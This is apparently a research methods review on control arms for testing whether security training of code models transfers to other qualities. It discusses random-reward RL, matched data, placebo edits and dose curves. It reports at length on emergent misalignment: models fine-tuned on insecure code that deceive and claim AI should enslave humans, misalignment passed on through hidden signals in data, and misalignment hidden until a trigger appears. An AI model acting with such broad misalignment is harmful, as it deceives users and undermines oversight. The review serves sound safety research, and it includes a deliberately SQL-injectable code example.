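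**Test contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems before, and training may only make it more likely to recall the answers. According to Mao and colleagues, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found signs of this in Qwen2.5. It also found that in training on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced lasting gains but random rewards did not.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model and argues that training activates a shortcut to memorized answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That assumes part of the conclusion, since a model can improve on a question for other reasons. Contamination probably explains much of the Qwen result on MATH-500, but Mao and colleagues also obtained large gains from random rewards on generated problems.

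**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit because random rewards reinforce fewer of their mistakes. Suppose n of a model's G answers are correct. Compared with perfect grading, random grading costs the correct answers an expected

n(G − n) / G

in total reward, measured relative to the group mean. With 16 answers, this loss is 4 if half are correct but only 1.75 if 14 are.

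The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve. A perfect grader would give the correct answers a total advantage of exactly n(G − n)/G, so random rewards remove all of this signal on average, however strong the model is.

The experiments give the idea more support. A distilled Llama model and the larger QwQ-32B improved, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped improving when the researchers trained it on harder problems. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, because the model's base and teacher models both showed signs of exposure to MATH-500. The small Qwen model's failure is more informative because it suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce the gains.

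### What random rewards reveal about the starting model

Mao and colleagues took 37 versions of OLMo-2-7B saved during its original training. Some came from pre-training, mostly on web text, and the others from "mid-training", on a more selective mixture that included school mathematics. The researchers trained each version for 500 more steps on generated arithmetic problems, with four answers per problem, and rewarded answers either for being correct or by coin toss. The table shows four of the versions.

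| Version of OLMo-2 | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain, correct rewards (points) | Mean gain, coin toss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pre-training | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Start of mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 |
| End of mid-training | 20.5 | about +79 | about −7 |

The gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four ended between 2.5% and 17.5%. Only three of the twelve mid-training versions gained more than ten points on average from coin tosses. Of the coin-toss runs, 15 of 96 from mid-training versions ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 from pre-training versions.

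To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its answers, the researchers trained two versions on identical answers with identical random rewards, and without clipping. When both were trained on the mid-training version's answers, the mid-training version gained 13.7 points and the pre-training version gained 2.9. When both were trained on the pre-training version's answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6 points. The gains varied too much between runs for these differences to pass the planned significance tests. A related test did pass, showing that the mid-training version's accuracy changed more than the pre-training version's, whether up or down, when both were trained on the pre-training version's answers. So the starting weights seem to matter as well as the quality of the sampled answers.

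In some runs, the researchers replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Four gained more than ten points, but eight fell to 5% or below, and the average dropped to 17.5%. When they removed the instruction, every run ended between 14.5% and 23%. The two sets of random tokens differed slightly in other ways, so the instruction may not explain the whole contrast. Still, naming the kind of task in the prompt can apparently make training with random rewards much more disruptive, even when the prompt contains no task to solve.

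Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about which answers are right, so any gain must draw on what the model and its prompts already contain, although the complete skill need not have existed beforehand. Some of the gains may not involve arithmetic. The usual scoring method looked for a number anywhere in the output, and some models answered the question, then invented another and answered that too. When the researchers ignored everything after the first invented question, the version from the end of pre-training scored 41.5% before any extra training, compared with 2.5% under the usual method. All 15 runs that ended at 50% or higher fell below 50% when the answer also had to follow the requested format.

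### Why the untouched model is the wrong baseline

Code models have habits that random rewards could amplify in the same way, such as writing short functions, adding type annotations or parameterizing queries. In the earlier example, the trained arm's code had 15 maintainability problems per thousand lines, down from 20 in the untouched model (all numbers here are invented). If training on random rewards alone lowers the figure to 16, only one point of the five-point drop needs an explanation involving security or correctness. If random rewards instead raise the figure to 23 and the trained arm stays at 20, a comparison with the untouched model shows no change and misses a possible benefit of three points.

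The published evidence comes mostly from mathematics, but Mao and colleagues also trained OLMo-2 on short Python problems, with one of the tests in each prompt. Coin-toss rewards never produced a model that solved more than 1.5% of the problems when training began from a pre-training version. The last mid-training version started at 0%. With coin-toss rewards, one of its eight runs reached 19% and the others stayed at 0.5% or below, while correct rewards brought it to between 20.5% and 27%. The first mid-training version started at 7%, and its eight coin-toss runs averaged slightly under 5%, although the best reached 19%.

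Based on these results, a random-reward arm could plausibly change code quality, but the direction of the change is unclear. The researchers scored only whether programs passed their tests, not whether they were secure or easy to maintain. A current code model also starts from a much higher level, so random rewards may improve it less and harm it more.

### Choosing what to randomize

Assigning rewards by a fair coin may change the model more than the real reward does. A group of four programs causes an update only if its rewards include both a 1 and a 0. If a security reward accepts each program independently with a probability of 10%, about 34% of groups meet this condition, compared with 87.5% under a fair coin. Shuffling the real rewards avoids this mismatch.

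In a hypothetical group of four programs, A works and is secure, B and C work but are insecure, and D is valid Python but fails its tests. The correctness-gated security reward gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Control | Rewards for A, B, C and D | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 or 1 at random for each | Reinforcement learning changes the code even without information in the reward |
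| Real rewards shuffled within a group | A single 1, given to any of the four | The choice of requests that cause updates matters, not which program earned the reward |
| Real rewards shuffled across requests | Four rewards drawn from the whole batch | The overall share of rewards is enough to cause the change |
| Format-only reward | 1, 1, 1, 1 | The model only learned to produce complete, readable outputs |
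| Correctness-only reward | 1, 1, 1, 0 | Practice at writing working code caused the change |

Shuffling rewards within a group gives every program an average advantage of zero, as the coin does. But shuffling doesn't change a group whose rewards are identical, so that group still causes no update. If every date parser in a group works and counts as secure, for example, the group contributes nothing, and the training concentrates on requests where the model sometimes writes vulnerable code. The grader therefore still influences which requests affect the training. Shuffling across requests removes that influence, because a group of date parsers can then receive a mixture of 1s and 0s. A difference between the two shuffled arms would suggest that the choice of requests matters.

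A format-only reward depends on the output, so it isn't random. It might give 1 for a single complete block of valid Python and 0 for anything else. This control matters when stray text or unfinished functions affect the held-out measurements. In the DiffuCoder experiment described earlier, a reward for containing any code produced most of the apparent benefit of a Pylint reward. Once almost every output has the right format, a format-only reward has little further effect.

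The correctness-only reward is also informative, and it can have a much larger effect than random rewards. In the REAL experiments, it made almost all of the database programs insecure. The comparison with the trained arm isn't exact even when both use the same tests and time limits, because three programs in the example earn a reward instead of one, and the algorithm may update on different requests.

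Shuffling the security scores only among the working programs in each group gives a closer match. In the example, the single 1 could go to A, B or C, but not D. The model still learns to write working code, and each group still gets the same number of rewards, but the reward no longer favours secure programs. If the team can run only one control for a correctness-gated reward, this is probably the best choice. A coin-toss arm is easy to add because it needs no grader during training.

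Reversing the reward, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* did in one of its tests, would teach the model to write vulnerable code, so it is not a random control.

The team can also check the three explanations from mathematics. If it runs the coin-toss arm with and without clipping, a difference in held-out quality would point to clipping. Using tasks written after the model's training data ended makes memorized solutions unlikely. Repeating the experiment on a second base model shows whether the result depends on the tendencies of the first.

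A single run with random rewards is a poor control. When Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training version on ordinary arithmetic problems and set the rewards by coin toss, three of 32 runs gained more than ten points and 15 fell to 5% accuracy or below. If one run in eight produces a large gain, a team that makes only three runs has a 67% chance of seeing none. The team should set the number of runs in advance, score each one after the same number of updates, and report the individual results as well as the mean. Picking the best run would bring held-out information back into the experiment. The report should also include collapsed runs, but they would make almost any trained arm look good by comparison, which is another reason to score working programs separately.

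## Control arms with matched data

A team that trains on examples has no rewards to randomize, so it needs a different control. The matched-data arm starts from the same model and trains on the same requests, but its answers resemble the security examples in everything except security. Comparing the two arms cancels out the effects of whatever their data have in common.

Training examples can have large effects on a model's code besides the quality they are meant to teach. Thousands of requests about online shops may lead a model to write every function as if it belonged to one. Short example programs make the model's own programs shorter, which changes any score that depends on length. The model also learns the habits of whoever wrote the examples, such as how often to write comments and whether to add text around the code. Any of these effects could change the maintainability of a date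 parser the model writes.

The format of training data can matter more than its subject. Li and colleagues, who halved misalignment by changing only the format, also compared the directions in a model's activations that push it towards misaligned answers. In a Qwen model, the directions learned from bad medical advice and from unpopular aesthetic tastes, both in chat format, had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. The average was only 0.46 between the directions learned from the medical advice in chat format and from the same advice rewritten as code.

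The same model also has to write the data for both arms, because of subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model passed its misalignment on to another model through number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. If one model writes the security examples and a different one writes the controls, the two arms could therefore differ in hidden signals too.

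### Building the matched data

The natural security level for the matched programs is that of the starting model's own programs. If 60% of those are secure, 60% of the matched programs should be too. A control made up entirely of vulnerable programs would instead test the effect of training a model to write vulnerable code.

The team can build both datasets from one set of programs:

1. The starting model writes one program for each request, and a copy goes into each dataset.
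2. If the program is vulnerable, an editor other than the starting model makes the smallest possible fix in the security copy.
3. The same editor makes a placebo edit in the matched copy, which changes the same lines without making them safer.
4. The team compares the two datasets on length, formatting and style, and repairs any differences that the fixes don't explain.
5. Both arms train on the requests in the same order, with the same settings and several random seeds.

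For the order lookup, the vulnerable line and its placebo edit could look like this:

```python
q = "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + n + "'"
```

```python
q = "SELECT total FROM orders WHERE customer = '%s'" % n
```

Both lines let an attacker insert commands. Python's newer f-strings would be just as vulnerable, but many reviewers find them easier to read, so using them would make the control code somewhat more maintainable. If the team trains with a masked loss, the matched arm's mask should cover the tokens of the placebo edit.

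Suppose the team has 2,000 requests and the starting model's program is vulnerable in 800 cases. The datasets then differ only in those 800 programs. To compare features with different units, the team can use the standardized difference

D = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages in the two datasets and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as balanced. All the numbers in this table are invented, and for simplicity both datasets have the same standard deviation.

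| Feature | Security data | Matched data | Standard deviation | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure programs | 100% | 60% | – | Intended |
| Length in tokens | 118 | 114 | 60 | 0.07 |
| Characters per name | 5.9 | 5.8 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Answers with text around the code | 2% | 2% | 14% | 0.00 |
| Comment lines per 100 lines | 11 | 7 | 13 | 0.31 |
| Branches per program | 3.48 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.16 |

Comments and branches both differ between the two datasets, but only the comments need correcting. The editor had explained most of the security fixes in a comment and left the placebo edits unexplained, so the team deletes those comments and compares the datasets again. The extra branches can stay because they come from the fixes themselves. If a fix adds 1.2 branches on average and 40% of the programs needed a fix, the expected difference is 0.48 branches per program, which matches the table.

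Two datasets may both average 115 tokens per program even if one consists of medium-sized programs and the other mixes very short programs with very long ones, so the team should also compare the share of programs in several length bands. The team can then use the classifier from the data audit to look for combinations of features that the table doesn't show.

### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known use of such controls is the experiment that discovered emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that didn't mention security, each answered only with code that contained a vulnerability. On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

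The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and some of them said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Three control models had different training data:

| Training data | Main difference from the insecure-code data | Misaligned answers |
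|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4o) | No fine-tuning | 0% |
| Insecure code | – | 20% |
| Secure code | The answers have no vulnerabilities | No similar misalignment |
| Insecure code on request | The user asks for vulnerable code, for example for teaching | No similar misalignment |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Different requests and answers | No similar misalignment |

The secure-code control makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on code was enough to cause the misalignment. Another control, a model trained to comply with harmful requests, tests whether the insecure code had simply undone GPT-4o's safety training. That model complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code model usually still refused them.

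The teaching control is the most informative because its answers are the same insecure programs. If the vulnerable code alone caused the misalignment, this model should have become misaligned too. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent explains the difference. An assistant that gives vulnerable code to an unsuspecting user appears to harm that user, whereas one that supplies an example for a security class is helping.

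The control shows that the effect depends on how the answer relates to the request, but it does not show that the model represents anyone's intent. The model may have learned a narrower rule, such as writing vulnerable code when asked to. Any broader change could also appear only alongside such requests, since later work found that some interventions only hide misalignment until a trigger appears.

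A code-quality experiment can use the same idea by adding an arm that pairs the same secure programs with requests for protection against SQL injection. If the model's date parsers become easier to maintain only when the training requests don't mention security, the programs alone can't explain the improvement. The model may have learned that a good answer takes care of things the user didn't ask for, which is close to the general tendency the experiment is meant to detect.

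Betley and colleagues also show how a control can prevent a premature conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code, with five seeds per dataset, and tested it every ten steps. Early in training, the probability of choosing misaligned options changed quickly in both arms. The arms separated only after about 40 steps, when the probability kept rising for the models trained on insecure code but levelled off or fell for those trained on secure code. A researcher who had compared the insecure-code models only with the original model at step 30 would have attributed to insecure code a change that secure code also produced.

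Another experiment in "Emergent Misalignment" matched the source of the training data more carefully by having GPT-4o write all of it. GPT-4o wrote number sequences under a system prompt telling it to be "evil and misaligned", and models trained on these sequences showed emergent misalignment. For the controls, GPT-4o wrote sequences with a prompt to be helpful or with no system prompt, and training on those produced little or no misalignment. Because the same model wrote all the data, patterns common to GPT-4o's output can't explain the difference.

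### When the prompts do not match

The secure-code control may be less closely matched than it seems. Betley and colleagues describe its data as parallel to the insecure data, with secure answers for all 6,000 prompts. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. If so, the arms differ in what users ask for as well as in the security of the answers.

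This probably doesn't overturn the main result. Both datasets contain ordinary coding requests, and a different selection of them is unlikely to raise misalignment from almost nothing to 20%. The teaching control also suggests that the combination of request and answer is responsible, and that evidence doesn't rely on the secure data. But a code-quality experiment may be trying to measure a much smaller effect, such as two fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines, and a different set of requests could easily cause a change of that size.

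Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. They trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and trained a control model for each combination. For twelve of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers. For the thirteenth, insecure code, the control used Betley and colleagues' secure-code data.

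They measured each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

For example, if the rate of discriminatory answers rises from 10% to 28%, Δ is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20. The table shows average shifts for some of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | After misaligned data | After control data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
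| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Average of all eight | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

Training on the control data hardly changed the models on average, so almost all of the increase in bad answers after the misaligned data depends on what the training answers said. The control models also answered the same benchmark questions, which is evidence that the questions themselves did not provoke the bad answers.

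Models trained on the misaligned data scored 0.429 higher on deception than the starting models and 0.543 higher than the controls. The extra 0.114 is there because training on good answers made the control models less deceptive. A control trained on good answers is therefore not always neutral, which is another reason to keep the matched programs at the starting model's own level of security.

After training on the secure code, Ministral-3-14B had an average shift of 0.275, while none of the other 103 control models exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues think that training on code in general may explain part of the shift they measured in this model after training it on insecure code. A control with matching prompts would have shown how much of that shift it explains.

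This is weak evidence about prompt matching. With the same secure code, the other seven models stayed at or below 0.090, so poorly matched prompts did not usually cause a problem. Ministral also changed more than any other model after training on the misaligned data and lost 6.7 points on general capability tests, so it may simply be easy to disturb. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so one unusual run could have produced the outlier.

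Their results also limit how far the 20% figure applies. On Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, the insecure-code data produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight open-weight models. Some of EMERGE's more specific measures still changed, including discrimination, which shifted by 0.18. A team that sees no effect on one broad score should therefore check the individual qualities before concluding that nothing transferred.

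### The same code with and without smells

In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison of training data for a code quality. They started with CodeSearchNet-Python, which contains about 450,000 GitHub functions with descriptions. The analyzer SonarQube found 203,180 code smells of ten types, including unconventional names, long parameter lists and needlessly complex logic. The researchers had DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rewrite the affected code, which removed 91.6% of the smells.

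They then fine-tuned three models on the original functions and on the cleaned ones. Each model wrote functions for 1,000 descriptions not in the training data, and SonarQube counted the code smells in those functions.

| Model | Untouched | After original data | After cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

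Training on the cleaned data reduced smells by 61% to 83% compared with training on the original data. Training on the original data made all three models slightly worse, so the reduction is a little smaller, 59% to 79%, when compared with the models before training on either dataset. SonarQube both selected the code to clean and scored the results, so the models may have learned to satisfy its rules more than to write maintainable code.

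The models trained on cleaned data also became better at filling in a missing line of code. Qwen's completions passed the tests in 88.3% of cases, compared with 78.7% after training on the original data and 81.6% with no fine-tuning. GitHub developers wrote the original functions, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rewrote parts of them for the cleaned data. The improvement could therefore reflect transfer from tidiness to correctness, or the models may have learned to complete code better by imitating a stronger model.

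In 50 projects with usable tests, 8.7% of the rewrites also introduced errors, so the cleaned dataset probably contains more faulty functions than the original. This makes the gain in code completion more surprising, but it also means that the datasets differ in more than their smells.

A placebo rewrite would have controlled for the difference in authorship. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 could have edited the same functions without removing their smells, for example by replacing one unconventional name with another. If models trained on these functions had also improved at code completion, cleaner code would not have been the reason for that improvement.

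Xue and colleagues measured code smells, code completion and code search, but not security, running time or the tests the models write. Their data could support a held-out experiment if someone retrained the models and measured those qualities.

### When matching removes the quality itself

A team can also overmatch the arms by equalizing a feature that is part of the trained quality. The control arm then receives some of the training it is supposed to lack, or the trained arm loses some of its training.

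In the smell study, unconventional names account for 133,323 of the 203,180 smells, or about two thirds. If the researchers had matched the two datasets on naming style, they would have removed most of the difference in the quality they wanted to train. Names also account for 108 of the 133 smells that the cleaned data removed from the functions DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote.

Whether a feature belongs to the quality also depends on how the team defines the quality. In one example from the study, the cleaning tool renamed a function from `Eq` to `equality`. The new name is more informative, but SonarQube flagged the old one only because its naming rule requires at least three characters and no capitals, so `aaa` would also have passed. A team that wants to train informative names could therefore match the datasets on this rule and still leave a difference in how informative the names are.

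When the trained quality is security, the team can decide whether to match a feature in the control data by removing it and checking whether the program becomes less secure. Removing the branch that checks a file path brings the vulnerability back, so the branch is part of the fix and should stay unmatched. Comments that explain the branch can be matched, because the program is just as secure without them. If the experiment trained readability instead, those comments would be part of the trained quality.

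It is sometimes unclear whether a feature of the code counts as part of security. For example, a more descriptive name for a cleaned input may help a programmer avoid using the raw input by mistake, although it doesn't change how the finished program behaves. The team can train two control arms, one matched on such names and one not. Suppose the trained arm has 15 maintainability problems per thousand lines, the control arm matched on names has 16 and the other control arm has 17 (invented numbers). The estimated transfer is then 2 problems if the names count as part of security and 1 if they don't, and the team should report both figures.

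### Reversed quality and unrelated skills

A reversed-quality arm trains a model on vulnerable programs for the same requests. It tests whether reducing security also reduces maintainability. Because the two arms shift security in opposite directions, comparing them may reveal a link too weak to detect otherwise. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model is an example.

But a reversed arm is a poor baseline because training on vulnerable code can itself do harm. If the reversed arm in the same invented example ends with 23 maintainability problems per thousand lines, the trained arm has 8 fewer problems than the reversed arm but only 2 fewer than the loosely matched arm. The other 6 come from the harm done by the vulnerable code. Even clear evidence of that harm would not show that secure code improves maintainability, because a model may have much more room to get worse than to improve.

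An unrelated-skill arm trains the model on a task unrelated to the qualities in the experiment, such as translating database queries between two products' dialects. It can't control for the effects of prompts or topic because its requests are different. But it does teach the model something new, while the matched arm may teach it very little.

This weakness of matched data follows from using the starting model's own programs. If the model samples programs y for a request x in the ordinary way, the average direction of a fine-tuning step on them is

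E[∇ log p(y | x)] = Σ p(y | x) ∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ Σ p(y | x) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Single steps still move the model, but they have no consistent direction at the start. Security fixes do push the model in a consistent direction, and so they may change it much more than the matched data do. The matched arm could then show less drift than the security arm actually had, and the team would mistake the remainder for transfer. Placebo edits reduce this problem because they are also unusual for the model, but they may not remove it.

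The team can measure how much each arm changes the probabilities that the model assigns to a fixed set of ordinary programs. If the security arm changes them far more than the matched arm does, the team should train an arm on an unrelated skill until its change is about as large. If date parsers become easier to maintain in that arm too, the security arm's gain could come from the size of the change rather than from what the model learned about security, even if the matched arm shows no gain.

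## Varying the amount of training

A model trained on 1,000 security examples might write code that is no easier to maintain, while the same model trained on 4,000 might show a clear improvement. The improvement could also level off after a few hundred examples, or the code could end up harder to maintain than before if training goes on too long. A team that tests only one amount of training can't tell which of these patterns its model follows.

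The amount of training has affected results in research on emergent misalignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method for preventing misalignment by restricting some of a model's internal features. It worked well for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned when training continued. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward incorrect answers. Misalignment grew as training went on, but the answers also became less coherent, so they evaluated the latest version of the model that was still mostly coherent. A code model trained for too long could likewise get worse at everything, which would hide any transfer.

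### Four measures of dose

The easiest way to plan different amounts of training is to vary the number of distinct examples, but this usually changes the number of optimizer steps (updates to the model's weights) as well. With 25 examples per step and one pass through the data, 250 examples give 10 steps and 4,000 give 160. The model trained on 4,000 has seen a wider range of vulnerabilities and had more opportunity to drift. To separate the effect of more examples from that of more steps, the team can train another model on the 250 examples for 16 passes, which also takes 160 steps.

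Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code for a fixed number of steps and varied how many distinct programs each model saw. Models that saw fewer distinct programs became less misaligned, so the number of updates alone can't explain the effect. Repetition may be part of the reason, though. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) points out that a fixed number of updates makes fewer passes through a larger dataset. A model that sees the same 250 programs 16 times may memorize them.

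Examples also differ in how much they affect the model. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimated the influence of individual training examples on misalignment and concluded that treating all harmful examples alike misses key aspects of the effect. The team should therefore draw several random sets of 250 programs instead of one.

Optimizer steps are a good measure of the amount of training when comparing arms with the same settings, but a step changes the model more at a high learning rate than at a low one. The number of examples per step also matters.

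A third option is to keep the dataset at 4,000 programs and vary the share of security examples, for instance 10%, 50% and 100%. Every arm then trains for the same number of steps, so drift varies less between arms. The remaining programs should come from the matched data, because deliberately vulnerable programs would train the model to write less secure code.

The last measure is the gain on the trained dimension, such as a rise in the share of secure programs from 60% to 82% on separate test tasks. Unlike the other three, it is a result of training, so the team can't set it directly.

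### Why achieved gain makes arms comparable

SafeCoder's results with and without masks showed that models can learn very different amounts of security from the same examples. If a masked arm improves maintainability more than an unmasked one, this may be because it learned more security. Arms trained with rewards and arms trained on examples have no common unit of data.

Plotting held-out change against achieved gain puts them on one scale. Let s(n) be the percentage of secure programs after dose n, and let q_T(n) and q_C(n) be the number of maintainability problems per thousand lines in the trained and control arms. The team plots

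H(n) = q_C(n) − q_T(n) against G(n) = s(n) − s(0)

A positive H means that the trained arm has fewer problems than its control. The control arm should not become more secure, so plotting it separately against its own security gain would not be useful. Instead, the team has to calculate the difference between the two arms at the same number of examples and steps, then plot that difference against the trained arm's gain.

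If one arm has gains of 10 and 22 points and another has a gain of 16, the team can estimate the first arm's H at a gain of 16 by drawing a straight line between its two points. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, go further and divide the change in other subject areas by the level reached in the trained one.

Achieved gain has two weaknesses as a measure of dose. Once nearly every program is secure, the gain stops growing, although the model may still be changing. Some runs may also never reach the gain at which the team wants to compare arms. Leaving those runs out would restrict the comparison to runs in which the model learned security easily, so the team should report how many runs fell short of that gain.

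### Checkpoints or separate runs

The team can save versions of one model during training, called checkpoints, or train a new model for each amount of training. Using checkpoints takes little compute and shows when a change begins. But checkpoints from one run are not independent results. They share a starting seed and an order of examples, so one unusual run can distort the whole curve.

The learning rate can make a checkpoint from a longer run differ from a separate run of the checkpoint's length. Many projects lower the rate steadily to zero by the end of training. After 1,000 of 4,000 examples, the rate is still at 75% of its initial value, whereas at the end of a separate run on 1,000 examples it is zero. For its longer runs, *BLOCK-EM* replaced a rate that fell to zero with a constant rate half as high as the old starting value. This made the average update size in the first pass roughly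 comparable to that in the shorter runs, but the paper doesn't rely on comparing the two.

A sensible plan is to use checkpoints from one or two pilot runs to find where the curve bends, then train separate models with several seeds around that point. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which studies a method for changing a model's behaviour through its activations, requires at least five doses over at least a fourfold range before fitting a curve. In one of its cases, the response rate was 0.72 at dose 4 and zero at doses 8, 12, 16 and 32. The rate fell to zero somewhere between doses 4 and 8, so another dose above 8 would not have helped to locate the drop.

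### The curves that each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What happens as training increases | What happens at the same security gain |
|---|---|---|
| General disposition | Several held-out qualities improve beyond the controls, even in date parsers | The improvement is similar with different security data |
| Narrow skill | Scores change on tasks that need a security fix and level off when security does | The size of the change matches the effect of the fixes |
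| Leak | The leaked quality keeps improving as the model sees more leaked material | Data with more leaked material produce a larger improvement |
| Drift | The trained and control arms change together | The difference from the control stays near zero |

The prediction for a narrow skill follows from the earlier estimate of mechanical overlap. If each additional fix changes a score by d on average, plotting the score against the share of programs with fixes gives a straight line with slope d. For date parsers, the line is flat.

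It is harder to predict when a general disposition would emerge. The model might first learn to avoid vulnerabilities and only later generalize to other qualities. But *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a general solution was more stable and efficient than one confined to the training task. If code quality works the same way, maintainability could improve along with security from the start. The timing of a rise in maintainability is therefore not enough to identify a general disposition.

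### An invented series

Suppose the team trains separate models on 250, 1,000 and 4,000 security examples, with a matched-data arm at each size. The percentages are the share of programs that are secure, and the problem counts are maintainability problems per thousand lines of date-parser code. All the numbers are invented.

| Examples | Secure programs, security arm | Secure programs, matched arm | Problems, security arm | Problems, matched arm | Estimated transfer |
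|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 20.0 | 20.0 | – |
| 250 | 70% | 60% | 19.0 | 19.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 60% | 17.4 | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| 4,000 | 85% | 61% | 15.0 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

More than half of the raw improvement at each size also appears in the matched arm. If the team had only the 250-example run, it would probably report no transfer, since a difference of 0.2 could easily be noise.

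Between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, security rises by only 3 points, but the estimated transfer more than doubles. If transfer were proportional to the security gain, it would have grown from 0.8 to about 0.9. A narrow skill can't easily explain this increase, and such a skill shouldn't affect date parsers. A general disposition that develops late could explain it, but so could a leak, because the model trained on 4,000 examples has seen four times as much leaked material. Three sizes are too few to show whether the curve rises steadily or jumps.

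### Misalignment after the task is learned

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a late rise of this kind in emergent misalignment. It trained 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds for nearly every model. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples in 43 steps and saved about eight checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the study measured how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned. The model also completed 240 neutral sentence beginnings three times each, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

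At the end of training, only two of the 12 models were significantly more misaligned with both seeds than their secure-code controls. The gaps were 3.06 and 4.42 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.02 and 1.21 points for Qwen3-235B. Three others showed a significant gap with only one seed. For each run that ended with a significant gap, the study then looked for the latest checkpoint without one. The table adds the approximate number of examples the model had seen by then.

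| Model | Latest checkpoint without a significant gap | Examples seen | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | Step 8 | 1,000 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | Step 8 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | Step 24 | 3,100 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | Step 12 | 1,500 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Step 28 | 3,600 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Step 36 | 4,600 | 98.5% |
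| Qwen3-30B-Base | Step 32 | 4,100 | 100% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by this point. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task.

This is good evidence that broad effects can lag behind the trained skill, but exactly when they begin is uncertain. A gap may exist even when it isn't statistically significant, and the study might have detected it earlier with more test prompts. Each extra step of "overtraining" used new programs rather than repeating old ones, so the additional data could have caused the misalignment as easily as the additional updates.

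The onset also depends on the test. The study tested some early-stopped models with system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour or mentioned code security. With several of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% after full training and 21–27% after training on secure code. Much of the change had apparently happened before the ordinary test could detect it. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was usually closer to its secure-code control.

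Thirteen runs got worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and seven got worse on the alignment test. In two of the 13, the decline began early, when one model had learned only 5.9% of the coding task and the other 0%. A code-quality experiment could similarly find that readability changes early and test thoroughness late, so the team needs to plot a separate curve for each quality.

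### Model size as part of the dose

Larger models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tended to become more misaligned (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o), but the paper acknowledges that one or two large models may be responsible for this. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1, also showed a significant gap with only one seed. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four large model families it tested, which is consistent with a size effect.

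Small models can also become misaligned when trained on other datasets, however. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports misalignment in all nine of its models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, training on reckless medical advice worsened all 12 models' scores on the alignment test, though some of the test's questions concern human safety, which is close to the training topic. The apparent size threshold may therefore apply mainly to insecure code. If a small code model shows no transfer at 4,000 examples, the team should try a larger model before concluding that security training doesn't transfer.

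### Mixtures of good and bad examples

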